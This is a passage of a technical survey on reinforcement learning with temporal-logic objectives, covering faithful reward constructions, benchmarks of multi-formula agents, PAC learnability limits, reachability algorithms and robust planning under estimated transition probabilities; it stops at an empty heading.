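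A run that fails after b accepting visits should be worth 0, but its return can be as high as $1-\gamma_B^{\,b}$, about 0.1 for ten visits when $\gamma_B$ = 0.99. The factor $\gamma_B$ must therefore also approach 1, and γ must approach 1 faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − $\gamma_B$) tends to 0. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy then converges to its probability of satisfying the formula. As long as both factors are below 1, the Bellman equation has only one solution, so the starting estimates don't matter.

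If γ is exactly 1, only accepting visits are discounted. V is then 1 for every n, so the agent loses nothing by being slow. The expected reward is the same as in the lottery with ζ = $\gamma_B$, but the agent gets its expected winnings at each visit instead of waiting for the draw. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) reshape their reward this way so that it arrives earlier. Voloshin and colleagues (2023) also discount by accepting visits instead of time and call this eventual discounting.

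Setting γ to 1 brings back the false solutions, for example in a component with no accepting state and no way out. Estimates that start at 0 stay at 0 there, but a neural network's initial estimates can take any value. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*.

| Construction | Reward | Discounting | When it is faithful |
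|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin pairs | Positive for one set, negative for the other | γ at every step | Not in general, even with γ close to 1 |
| Logically constrained, first version | Positive for reaching accepting sets | γ at every step | Not in general if there are non-accepting components |
| Lottery | 1 when the run ends, with probability 1 − ζ per accepting transition | None | ζ close enough to 1, or any ζ if certain success is possible |
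| Two discount factors | 1 − $\gamma_B$ per accepting visit | $\gamma_B$ in accepting states, γ elsewhere | Both factors close enough to 1, and γ much closer |
| Discounting by visits | 1 − $\gamma_B$ per accepting visit | $\gamma_B$ in accepting states, none elsewhere | $\gamma_B$ close enough to 1, if the learner avoids false solutions |

### Counting visits and imagining automaton states

An agent may still take a very long time to learn from a faithful reward. Shao (2025) describes two ways to speed up learning in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, both first published in a 2023 paper with Marta Kwiatkowska.

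The first adds a counter of accepting visits to the product MDP. The reward for a visit increases with the counter, up to a limit U, and the discount factor at that visit is 1 minus the reward. The agent therefore earns little from accepting states that it finds early but that don't lead to more accepting visits, which encourages it to keep exploring. Without the counter, the method is the same as the one by Bozkurt and colleagues with $\gamma_B$ = 1 − U.

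The second uses each real step several times. The automaton state does not affect where an action takes the robot, so the learner can work out what the same step would have done in every other automaton state and update all the estimates. Suppose the task is to reach a and then b, and the robot reaches b first. It makes no progress, but it learns that the same move would have completed the task if it had already visited a. These imagined steps follow the true transition probabilities, so Q-learning still converges to the same policy. Voloshin and colleagues use a similar idea, which they call counterfactual experience replay.

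In Shao's tests on Frozen Lake, the agents that used imagined steps learned the best policy after about 150,000 real steps. Three earlier methods, by Bozkurt, Hahn, Hasanbeig and their colleagues, had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million real steps. On a larger office task, imagined steps made each real step slower to process, but an agent with both imagined steps and the counter found the best policy in 27.5 seconds, compared with 96.8 seconds for one with only the counter.

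Shao proves that suitable values of U and γ exist for every finite MDP. For practical use, the thesis suggests U = 1/C, where C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run gets stuck in a rejecting component. This value can be too high. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and earns nothing when it fails, while another succeeds with probability 0.89 but passes ten accepting states on every failed run. With C = 10 and a constant reward of 0.1, a failed run of the second policy still earns 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The second policy's expected total is then about 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.65 ≈ 0.96, compared with 0.9 for the first, so the agent prefers the worse policy. As with the lottery, a safe value of U also depends on the gap between the best policy and the next best.

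When C is unknown, Shao replaces it with the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, but this value can be too low. Suppose a robot gets stuck only after succeeding at ten steps in a row, each with probability 1/2, and every failure sends it back to an accepting start state. The robot visits the start state 1,024 times on average, but the model has 11 states, so the formula gives 11/0.5 = 22.

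### One agent for many formulas

The agents described so far learn one formula at a time. Newer agents take a description of the formula as input, so a single policy can follow formulas that were not in its training. Guo and colleagues built SpecRLBench to compare such agents in 19 environment variants, including a grid of letters, colored zones for wheeled and walking robots, and a robot arm. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, first for formulas like those in training and then for kinds not used in training. Each figure covers 500 runs, and each of these formulas can be satisfied by a finite run.

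| Agent | What guides the policy | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Graph of the remaining formula | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals from a heuristic search | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| RAD-Embeddings | Pretrained encoding of the automaton | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL | Encoded sequence of subgoals | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | Current subgoal only | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

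The performance of GenZ-LTL, an earlier method by Guo and colleagues, drops the least on unseen formulas, probably because a new formula is often a new arrangement of familiar subgoals. GenZ-LTL also treats safety rules as hard constraints. On tasks that never end, it broke a safety rule in 0 to 5% of runs, compared with 3 to 37% for DeepLTL and 18 to 56% for GCRL-LTL. Guo and colleagues also gave teams of robots joint tasks without retraining them, and GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69 to 80% of runs on the tasks that a finite run can complete.

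Cloete and colleagues' system, PlatoLTL, handles tasks specified with numbers, such as moving a cube to a particular position. It includes these numbers in the description of the goal, so the agent doesn't need a separate symbol for every position. It also adds a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal. Φ(s) is the closeness of state s to that subgoal, minus its closeness to anything the agent must currently avoid. Each step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(start). PlatoLTL sets the final Φ to 0, so every policy gets the same total extra reward. The best policy therefore stays the same, even if the original reward favors the wrong one.

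The extra reward raised success from near zero to between 76 and 97% for a robot arm with colored cubes, depending on the formula. With two drones, success reached 84 to 96%. The extra reward made little difference for a walking robot and a grid world, where the agent already succeeded in most runs without it.

In *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) use the reward directly to train the part of the network that encodes the formula. Their system, LOTUS, handles only co-safe formulas. On avoidance tasks in a letter grid, its average return was 0.99 for familiar formulas, 0.92 for longer sequences and 0.65 when the agent had to satisfy more conditions at once. These returns don't determine the success rates. If success earns 1, a timeout 0 and a violation −1, a return of 0.65 could mean 65% successes and 35% timeouts, or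 about 82% successes and 18% violations.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the tasks and training settings differ. On familiar avoidance tasks in the letter grid, Zhang and colleagues report a return of 0.97 for LTL2Action and −0.08 for DeepLTL. In SpecRLBench, however, DeepLTL does better than LTL2Action on familiar letter tasks, 83% to 59%. A designer should therefore test candidate agents on formulas from the intended application.

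### Checking the formula instead of the reward

A high reward does not prove that the agent satisfies the formula. If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are available for testing, the designer can freeze the learned policy and use a model checker to compute its exact success probability, as Shao does with PRISM. The check must use the policy the agent will follow, because even correct values can leave ties between actions, and the success probability may depend on how those ties are broken.

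In larger environments, the designer has to run the agent and use a separate program to track the labels and the automaton. SpecRLBench sets its default reward to zero and measures success from the labels alone, so an agent cannot score well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. The designer should count successes, violations and timeouts separately. 500 independent runs without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

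For tasks that never end, the designer should also repeat the test with longer runs. If 3% of runs break a rule and the risk stays constant over time, about 26% of runs ten times as long will break it. The number of accepting visits should keep growing as the runs get longer. If it levels off, the agent has probably stopped making progress.

Retraining with different discount factors can reveal an unfaithful reward. On one of Shao's tasks, the agent failed to learn the best policy with γ = 0.9 or U = 0.5, but learned it with γ = 0.99 and U = 0.1. Raising γ or lowering U further did no harm. If the measured success probability still rises as γ approaches 1, the earlier γ was probably too low.

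## What learning can guarantee without a model

The rewards in the previous section are faithful only if a parameter such as ζ or γ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. No other reward or algorithm can remove this dependence if the agent must finish learning within a number of samples fixed in advance.

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ the designer picks, it returns a policy after at most N samples and, with probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's success probability is within ε of the best. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. The algorithm is efficient if N grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

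### Two buildings that look the same

A robot stands at a door with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other jams it permanently with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. In one building the left button opens the door, and in another the right one does. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a pair of MDPs with this structure.

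Always pressing the correct button succeeds with probability 1, and always pressing the other one succeeds with probability 0. Until the door opens or jams, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in. If p is one in a million, the door has only about a 0.1% chance of opening or jamming within a thousand presses. Mixing the buttons doesn't help, because a robot that presses left with probability x each time succeeds with probability x in one building and 1 − x in the other. It therefore cannot be within ε of the best success probability in both buildings if ε is below 0.5.

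After N presses, the robot has still seen nothing with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case its policy is wrong at least half the time in one of the buildings. The promise therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.1, this is about 160 presses if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The model always has three states and two actions, so no formula based only on the number of states and actions can cover every p.

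Discounting avoids the problem because it gives almost no weight to slow successes. Suppose γ = 0.99, p is one in a million, and opening the door earns a reward of 1. Pressing the correct button then has a value of only about 0.0001, and pressing the wrong one has a value of 0, so either choice is within 0.01 of optimal.

### Which temporal-logic goals are learnable

An LTL formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Reach a within 100 steps" is finitary, but reaching a without a deadline, avoiding c forever and patrolling forever are not. Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is efficiently PAC-learnable in all MDPs if and only if it is finitary. A finitary formula is learnable because the designer can turn it into a reward over a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms exist for such rewards.

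For the other direction, they show that every formula that is not finitary contains the door problem. Such a formula has a pattern that gives one verdict if the agent repeats it forever, but after any finite number of repetitions, some continuation gives the opposite verdict. For "always avoid c", the pattern is a step outside c and the continuation enters c. For "visit a infinitely often", the pattern is a step in a and the continuation stays away from a forever.

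Yang and colleagues then label the states so that waiting at the door produces the pattern. For the two rules just mentioned, the run continues the pattern forever if the door opens and follows the continuation that breaks the rule if the door jams. With probability 1, the run satisfies the formula if and only if the door opens, so an algorithm that could learn the formula could also solve the door problem. The result holds even for learners that can try any action in any state without first reaching it.

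They also tested existing algorithms, including Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm with two discount factors. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy in 90% of trials rose steeply.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a similar result for safety goals under a more lenient requirement. The learner never has to stop. It outputs a policy after every step, and at most N of these may be worse than the tolerance allows. Suppose a robot can stay in one parking bay or move permanently to another. In one version of the problem, the first bay floods with probability p per step, and in the other version, the second bay does. A near-optimal policy for one version is bad for the other. If p is small enough, the learner almost certainly sees no flood during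 its first 2N + 1 steps, so it behaves the same way in both versions. Each of its 2N + 1 policies is bad in at least one version, so at least N + 1 of them are bad in the same version, which violates the requirement.

### Why no discounted reward can replace reachability

With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, for every fixed γ there is an MDP where maximizing the discounted reward does not maximize the probability of reaching the goal, as in the earlier choice between a short and a long route. Alur and colleagues prove that no other discounted reward avoids this, even one that depends on the agent's whole history and is designed with knowledge of the states, the actions and the goal.

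In their example, the agent can go straight for the goal or enter a waiting room. If going straight always works and the waiting room has no exit, the reward must favor going straight by some margin. Now suppose that going straight fails with a small probability and that each step in the waiting room has a tiny chance of leading to the goal. Waiting eventually succeeds with probability 1, so it is the better choice. But during the early steps both options look almost the same as before, and discounting makes the later steps count for almost nothing. If the two new probabilities are small enough, the reward still favors going straight.

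Average reward per step avoids this problem, since the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step after the agent has reached the goal. Le and colleagues extended this approach to all LTL goals in 2024. However, learning to maximize average reward also has no PAC guarantee without further assumptions, so translating LTL goals into average rewards does not make them learnable in a bounded number of samples.

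### What extra knowledge buys

The designer can get a stronger guarantee by adding a deadline, which changes the goal, or by supplying some knowledge about the environment.

| What the designer supplies | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No bound |
| A deadline of H steps | Polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, H, 1/ε and 1/δ |
| A lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities | Bounded, but possibly exponential in the number of states |
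| Which transitions exist | No bound in advance |
| A recurrence time T | About (states)³ × actions × T³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms |
| A bound L on how long successful runs take on average | Polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, L, 1/ε and 1/δ |

**A minimum probability.** If the designer knows that p is at least 0.001, the 1,609 presses from the lower bound are also enough. The robot presses one button until something happens, and guesses if nothing has happened after 1,609 presses. Designers sometimes know such a minimum, for example when they know the range of reaction rates in a chemical system.

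In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues used a minimum probability to obtain a PAC algorithm for reachability, but it needs impractically many samples. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger calculate in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) that it would need about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update on a protocol with 272 states. Their method counts the outcomes of each action and computes a margin of error for each probability. Suppose an action leads to the goal or a dead end with probability 0.5 each, and four of the first five tries fail. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the success probability is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the method typically gives an interval of about 0.45 to 0.55.

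A user can stop this method at any time and get an interval that is correct with high probability, but the interval may be as wide as 0 to 1. After 30 minutes, it was narrower than 0.1 on 5 of 11 test MDPs and had not narrowed on 2 others.

**Which transitions exist.** A robot that knows which button can open the door needs no samples. If both buttons can either open or jam the door, but one usually opens it and the other usually jams it, the robot again has to wait for rare events. A robot that knows the possible outcomes can then tell whether it has seen them all, but not how long that will take. This knowledge still helps a lot in practice: when Ashok and colleagues also gave their algorithm the number of possible outcomes of each action, the interval was narrower than 0.01 on all 11 MDPs.

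**Recurrence time.** Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) measures how quickly a run settles into this permanent behavior using the ε-recurrence time T. This is the smallest number of steps within which the run visits every state of such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all these policies. In the door example, T is about 3,000 for p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05.

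Their algorithm treats every action it has tried fewer than k times as certain to succeed, which encourages exploration. It repeatedly computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for T steps and updates its counts. It stops when the policy can reach only actions tried at least k times within T steps. With a suitable k, the final policy's success probability is within 6ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ.

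The required k is large. In one example from Perez and colleagues, a small grid, the product MDP has 12 states and 4 actions, T is 19, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1. Their formula then gives about 71 million tries per action in each state, which guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, so probably far fewer samples would have been enough.

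The designer also has to know T. The smallest probability can be used to compute an upper bound on T, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. On this grid, the smallest probability is 0.2 and T is 19, but the bound is about 22 billion.

**The length of successful runs.** If successful runs take L steps on average, at most a fraction L/H of them take more than H steps. A deadline of H = L/ε steps therefore lowers the success probability by at most ε and makes the goal finitary. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this idea from MDPs to games, with a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε. The two players can learn with separate algorithms and without seeing each other's states, but they have to cooperate during learning because an opponent could otherwise hide the moves it intends to use later.

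### Guessing the minimum probability

A learner without any of this knowledge can still have an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that the success probability of its policies converges to the best possible value with probability 1 as it collects more and more samples. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, achieve this by guessing the minimum probability and lowering the guess over time. In stage k, the guess $p_k$, the tolerance $\varepsilon_k$ and the failure probability $\delta_k$ all equal 2⁻ᵏ. Each stage has five steps:

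1. Simulate a number of runs, mostly following the actions that looked best in the previous stage but sometimes choosing at random. End a run when it reaches the goal or seems stuck in an end component.
2. Use the counts from all stages to compute a cautious lower estimate of each transition probability.
3. Merge each apparent end component into one state.
4. Compute bounds on the success probability. Any probability that the estimates leave unassigned counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound.
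5. Output a policy that is best according to the upper bounds, then start the next stage.

The algorithm cannot be certain that a set of states is an end component, because an action might have a rare outcome that leads out. It therefore requires at least

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta_C}{\ln(1-p_k)}$$

tries of every action that seems to stay inside. If one of these actions has an exit with probability at least $p_k$, then n tries miss it with probability at most $\delta_C$.

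At the door with p = 0.001, the robot seems stuck until the door opens or jams. Take $\delta_C$ = 0.001. In stage 4, the guess is 1/16, so the algorithm treats the door as an end component after 108 presses with no effect. All 108 presses have no effect about 90% of the time, so this conclusion is often wrong. In stage 10, the guess is 1/1,024, just below p. The algorithm now needs about 7,070 such presses, and the probability of missing the exit is below 0.001.

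The proof of convergence has three parts. First, once $p_k$ is below the true minimum probability, enough simulated runs make the policy of each stage $\varepsilon_k$-optimal with probability at least 1 − $\delta_k$. Second, there are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once $\varepsilon_k$ is smaller than this gap, any $\varepsilon_k$-optimal policy is optimal. Finally, the failure probabilities 2⁻ᵏ have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail.

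Every policy is therefore optimal from some stage on. This is stronger than both convergence of the success probability and the regret-free guarantee for LTL that Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani published in 2025, which allows suboptimal policies to keep appearing forever.

### Why the learner cannot tell when to stop

The final stage in this proof depends on the minimum probability and the gap, and the algorithm is given neither. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap, but it is too small to be useful. For a model with three states, two actions and probabilities in thousandths, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴², whereas the true gap at the door is 1. The tolerance does not fall to the bound until stage 138.

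No stopping rule can solve this in every model. Suppose a learner always stops eventually. In a building where neither button does anything, it stops within some number of presses, say a million, with probability 0.9. If p is small enough, a million presses will almost never affect the door in either of the original buildings. The learner will then usually stop within a million presses there too, without having seen any effect, and in one of the two buildings its policy will be wrong with probability at least about 0.45.

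On nine benchmarks, the policies of Palasamudram and colleagues reached their final success probability in stage 2 or 3 on average. On one of these benchmarks, a model of philosophers sharing forks, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could recognize the early policies as optimal. A user without those answers would see only that the policy had stopped changing, which also happens at the door before the robot gets its first evidence. The experiments also used practical adjustments because the proof requires a number of runs that can grow exponentially with the number of states.

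In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) obtain an asymptotic guarantee without estimating transition probabilities. Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without discounting. It fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of failure states at 0, and starts all other estimates at 0. It stores one estimate and one counter per state-action pair, whereas a learned model may need a number for every possible transition. A version that replays each run backward needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the previous best model-based method.

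Quasar requires that the MDP have no end components apart from the final states, so that every run ends with probability 1. The convergence proof then uses the expected time until a run ends in place of a discount factor, and the learner doesn't have to know this time. The door meets the requirement for any p above 0. Chang and Bansal point out that every MDP can be made to meet it by merging end components, but a learner has to find the components first, which again requires knowing which transitions exist.

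Their pseudocode stops when no estimate changes by more than a threshold during a run. If the robot's first run ends with a jammed door, every estimate is still 0, so the program stops after that run with the two buttons tied. The convergence guarantee applies only if the learner keeps doing runs.

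## Success probabilities that are too high because the model is wrong

A solver's bounds and certificates apply only to the model the designer supplies. The designer has usually estimated the model's transition probabilities from a limited number of trials, so some of the estimates will be too high. A planner that maximizes the probability of success is likely to choose actions that rely on those overestimates.

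### Choosing the best of ten equal routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take any of ten routes, each with a true success probability of 0.9. The designer tries each route 20 times and estimates its success probability as the share of successful trials. A given route succeeds in all 20 trials with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.1216, so at least one of the ten does with probability 1 − (1 − 0.1216)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73. In that case, the planner selects a route with an estimated success probability of 1. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about 0.986, even though each individual estimate averages 0.9.

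This is the optimizer's curse, a name that *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006). Each estimate reflects both the route's quality and luck. Choosing the highest estimate favors routes that were lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next 20 trials.

The curse can also lead to a worse choice. A route that succeeds 70% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding in all of its first three tries, and it then looks better than a route that has succeeded in 99 of 100. Lowering the reported probability afterward doesn't change which route was chosen. The 2025 paper therefore chooses a policy partly by how clearly later data are likely to show that it beats the current one.

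### How small errors grow

Errors in per-step success probabilities compound over long plans. If each of 50 steps works with probability 0.99, the plan succeeds with probability 0.61, but a planner that uses an estimate of 0.999 per step computes 0.95. Repeated choices have a similar effect. If a robot chooses among ten of the routes above on each of five legs, its average estimate of success for the whole trip is 0.986⁵ ≈ 0.93, while the true probability is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

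Tasks with many retries are sensitive to tiny errors in the model. On each attempt, the worn lock opens with probability 0.001 and breaks with probability 0.001, so the true probability of eventually opening it is 0.5. If the model underestimates the probability of breaking as 0.0005, the computed probability of success rises to 0.67. A record of 500 attempts has a 0.24 probability of containing at least one opening and no break. A model built from such a record has no transition to a broken lock, so the computed probability of success is 1.

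### Promised and realized success in experiments

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) compared predicted and simulated success rates for a drone that must reach a goal area within 64 steps, in strong turbulence, without hitting obstacles. The planner divided the drone's possible positions and velocities into 25,515 regions and used samples of the turbulence to estimate the probability that each action leads to each region. When the planner treated these estimates as exact, the drone succeeded much less often than predicted in 10,000 simulated flights per policy. A second version used a range for each probability and planned for the worst case within those ranges. The drone then succeeded at least as often as predicted at every sample size, and the predicted probability reached the required 0.75 with 3,200 samples.

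*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) compared learning methods by their estimation error, the predicted performance minus the true performance. Methods that learned point estimates were particularly prone to overestimating performance, while methods that learned ranges mostly underestimated it. In one test, the agent starts with 10 coins and can place six bets, each with a 20% chance of winning. Only the agent with point estimates departed from the best policy, and it needed almost 10,000 games to recover.

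Taking more samples of the random noise doesn't correct an error elsewhere in the model. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) simulated a drone whose mass could differ from the assumed value by up to 25%. The planner used 20,000 noise samples. When it ignored the uncertainty about the mass, the success probability it guaranteed was too high for 6% of the starting states when the mass was at the limits of this range. When it allowed for every mass in the range, the guarantee held for all starting states.

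### How much evidence near-certainty takes

If a route succeeds with probability p, it succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower confidence bound after n successes in n tries is the p for which this probability is 5%:

$$L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 tries, L is about 0.86, so a robot that succeeds every time could still have a true success probability of 0.9. To support a success probability of 0.999, the robot needs 2,995 tries without a failure. When there are no failures, the number of tries needed is roughly three divided by the failure probability that the designer wants to rule out. With one failure, the robot needs about 4,740 tries in total.

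These figures apply to a route that the designer chose before seeing the data. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with ten routes the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach about 40%. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, the designer can allow each route a 0.5% chance. Twenty successes then support a success probability of only 0.77, and supporting 0.999 takes about 5,300 tries of each route.

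### Planning for the worst case

An interval MDP has a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. A robust policy maximizes the success probability under the assumption that the true probabilities are the worst ones the ranges allow. Robust value iteration uses the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s'),$$

where p runs over all choices within the ranges of action a that add up to 1.

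Suppose the designer has tried dashing on the icy ramp much more often than creeping and has these ranges:

| Action at the top | Dock | Stairwell | Back to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| dash | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0 |
| creep | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

Starting with 1 for the dock and 0 elsewhere, the first sweep gives 0.69 for dashing and 0.34 for creeping, so the top gets the value 0.69. In the second sweep, the solver finds the worst case for creeping as follows:

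1. Give each outcome its lowest probability: 0.34, 0.04 and 0.44. This leaves 0.18 to distribute.
2. Give as much as possible to the worst outcome. The stairwell takes 0.12 and reaches its limit of 0.16.
3. Give the remaining 0.06 to the next worst outcome, the top, which now has 0.50.

Creeping is therefore worth 0.34 × 1 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.69 = 0.685. Dashing is still worth 0.69, so the values stop changing. The robust policy is to dash, with a computed success probability of 0.69.

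This guarantee holds if every true probability lies within its range. The lower bounds for all policies then hold at the same time, so choosing the policy with the highest bound doesn't reintroduce the optimizer's curse.

### From counts to ranges

A common way to get the ranges is Hoeffding's inequality. After N tries of an action, the true probability of an outcome lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

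of the observed share, except with probability γ. For all ranges to hold at once, the designer divides the permitted error among the transitions. The ramp has five, so an overall confidence of 99% leaves γ = 0.002 for each. The ranges above then take about 960 tries of creeping and 34,500 of dashing.

Dividing the error requires relatively few extra tries because γ appears inside a logarithm. At 99% confidence, a model with 1,000 transitions needs only 2.3 times as many tries per action as a single transition. Without this correction, the guarantee covers each range separately. In the drone experiment with turbulence, each range had 99% confidence, but the model had at least 9 million transitions. A later extension, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), gives a guarantee for the whole model.

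Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval than necessary when the success probability is near 1, because the interval's width doesn't depend on the observed share of successes. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.999 takes 1.5 million tries without a failure under Hoeffding's inequality, when 2,995 would be enough. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) instead uses the Wilson score interval, which is designed for counts of successes and failures and is much tighter. Both methods assume that the designer knows which transitions exist.

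### Ranges that stay valid whenever sampling stops

Many programs alternate between sampling and planning and stop as soon as the result is precise enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary confidence intervals are not valid when used this way. If a program computes a 95% confidence interval after 100 samples and another after 200, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. If it keeps checking forever, common intervals such as Hoeffding's can exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. According to Kueffner and colleagues, this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier methods, including those by Suilen and colleagues and by Perez and colleagues, whose algorithm uses the recurrence time.

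One repair is to give each check a share of the permitted error δ, such as δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on. This is valid, but with a check every 100 samples, the Hoeffding margin never falls below about 0.059 because the shares shrink too fast. Shares proportional to 1/i² for check i shrink more slowly and avoid this problem.

A confidence sequence gives a range after every try, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these ranges contain the true value. One construction that Kueffner and colleagues use keeps a score, starting at 1, for every candidate probability q. After each try, the program divides the outcome's probability under a forecast made from the earlier tries by its probability under q, and multiplies the score by the result. If q is the true value, the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that the score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The program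 can therefore discard q as soon as its score reaches 1/δ.

Suppose the forecast for the next success is (successes + 1)/(tries + 2). During a run of n successes, the forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/(n + 1). The score of q is then 1/((n + 1)qⁿ). With δ = 0.05, a run of 20 successes rules out every q below 0.74. The table compares this bound with the earlier ones, all at 95% confidence.

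| Situation | Lower bound after 20 successes in 20 tries | Tries without failure to support 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| One route, number of tries fixed in advance | 0.86 | 2,995 |
| Best of ten routes, number of tries fixed in advance | 0.77 | about 5,300 per route |
| One route, free to stop at any time | 0.74 | about 12,400 |
| One route, Hoeffding's inequality, number of tries fixed in advance | 0.73 | about 1.5 million |

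Kueffner and colleagues divide the permitted error among the state-action pairs and run a confidence sequence for each. The planner can use every new sample immediately and direct further sampling to promising actions. Their best method directly bounds the average value that an action leads to, rather than bounding the individual probabilities.

They compared 20 methods by the number of samples needed for a precise answer. A method's score is the number of samples it needed divided by the number the best method needed on the same model, averaged over the models. The new method scored 1.3, and the best version of the older approach with separate checks scored 5.9. A corrected and improved version of Ashok and colleagues' 2019 algorithm scored 50.

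### Are robust answers too pessimistic?

On the ramp, the robust policy dashes even though creeping may well succeed with probability 0.8. Trying creeping more often would fix this, but another kind of pessimism remains even when the ranges are as narrow as they can correctly be. Robust value iteration assumes the worst case for each action separately, and these worst cases may not be able to occur together. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this assumption rectangularity.

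Suppose a drone flies two legs in a crosswind of unknown direction. It fails on the first leg with probability w and on the second with probability 0.2 − w, where w is between 0 and 0.2. A wind that makes one leg more dangerous makes the other safer, so the success probability (1 − w)(0.8 + w) is always at least 0.8. An interval MDP allows both legs to have a failure probability of 0.2 at once, so its lower bound is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

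A parametric MDP avoids this by expressing the transition probabilities as functions of a few unknown quantities, such as w. It also lets the designer combine data. If 50 floor tiles are equally slippery, 60 tries on each without a slip count as 3,000 tries, enough to support a slip probability below 0.001. If the tiles differ, the combined estimate may be too low for the most slippery one.

The 2024 paper on parametric environments also deals with agents that will work in environments they have not seen. It draws 600 environments at random, uses 300 to choose a policy and computes a lower bound on the policy's performance in each of the other 300. It takes the lowest of these bounds as its performance guarantee, and a theorem limits the probability that the policy does worse than this in a new environment.

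For a drone, the method guaranteed a success probability of 0.710, and the true value in the worst sampled environment was 0.711. The theorem implies, with 99% confidence, that at most 2.7% of new environments have a value below the guaranteed one. In a test on 1,000 new environments, 0.3% did. The method can therefore be very precise, but the learner used up to a million runs in each environment, and the guarantee covers only environments from the same distribution as the samples.

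If the environment changes over time, old data can make a probability range narrow and wrong. Suilen and colleagues limit the weight of old data and let new data widen the range again. When they swapped the probabilities of two actions during learning, only their method found the best policy both before and after the change.

### Planning with a belief over models

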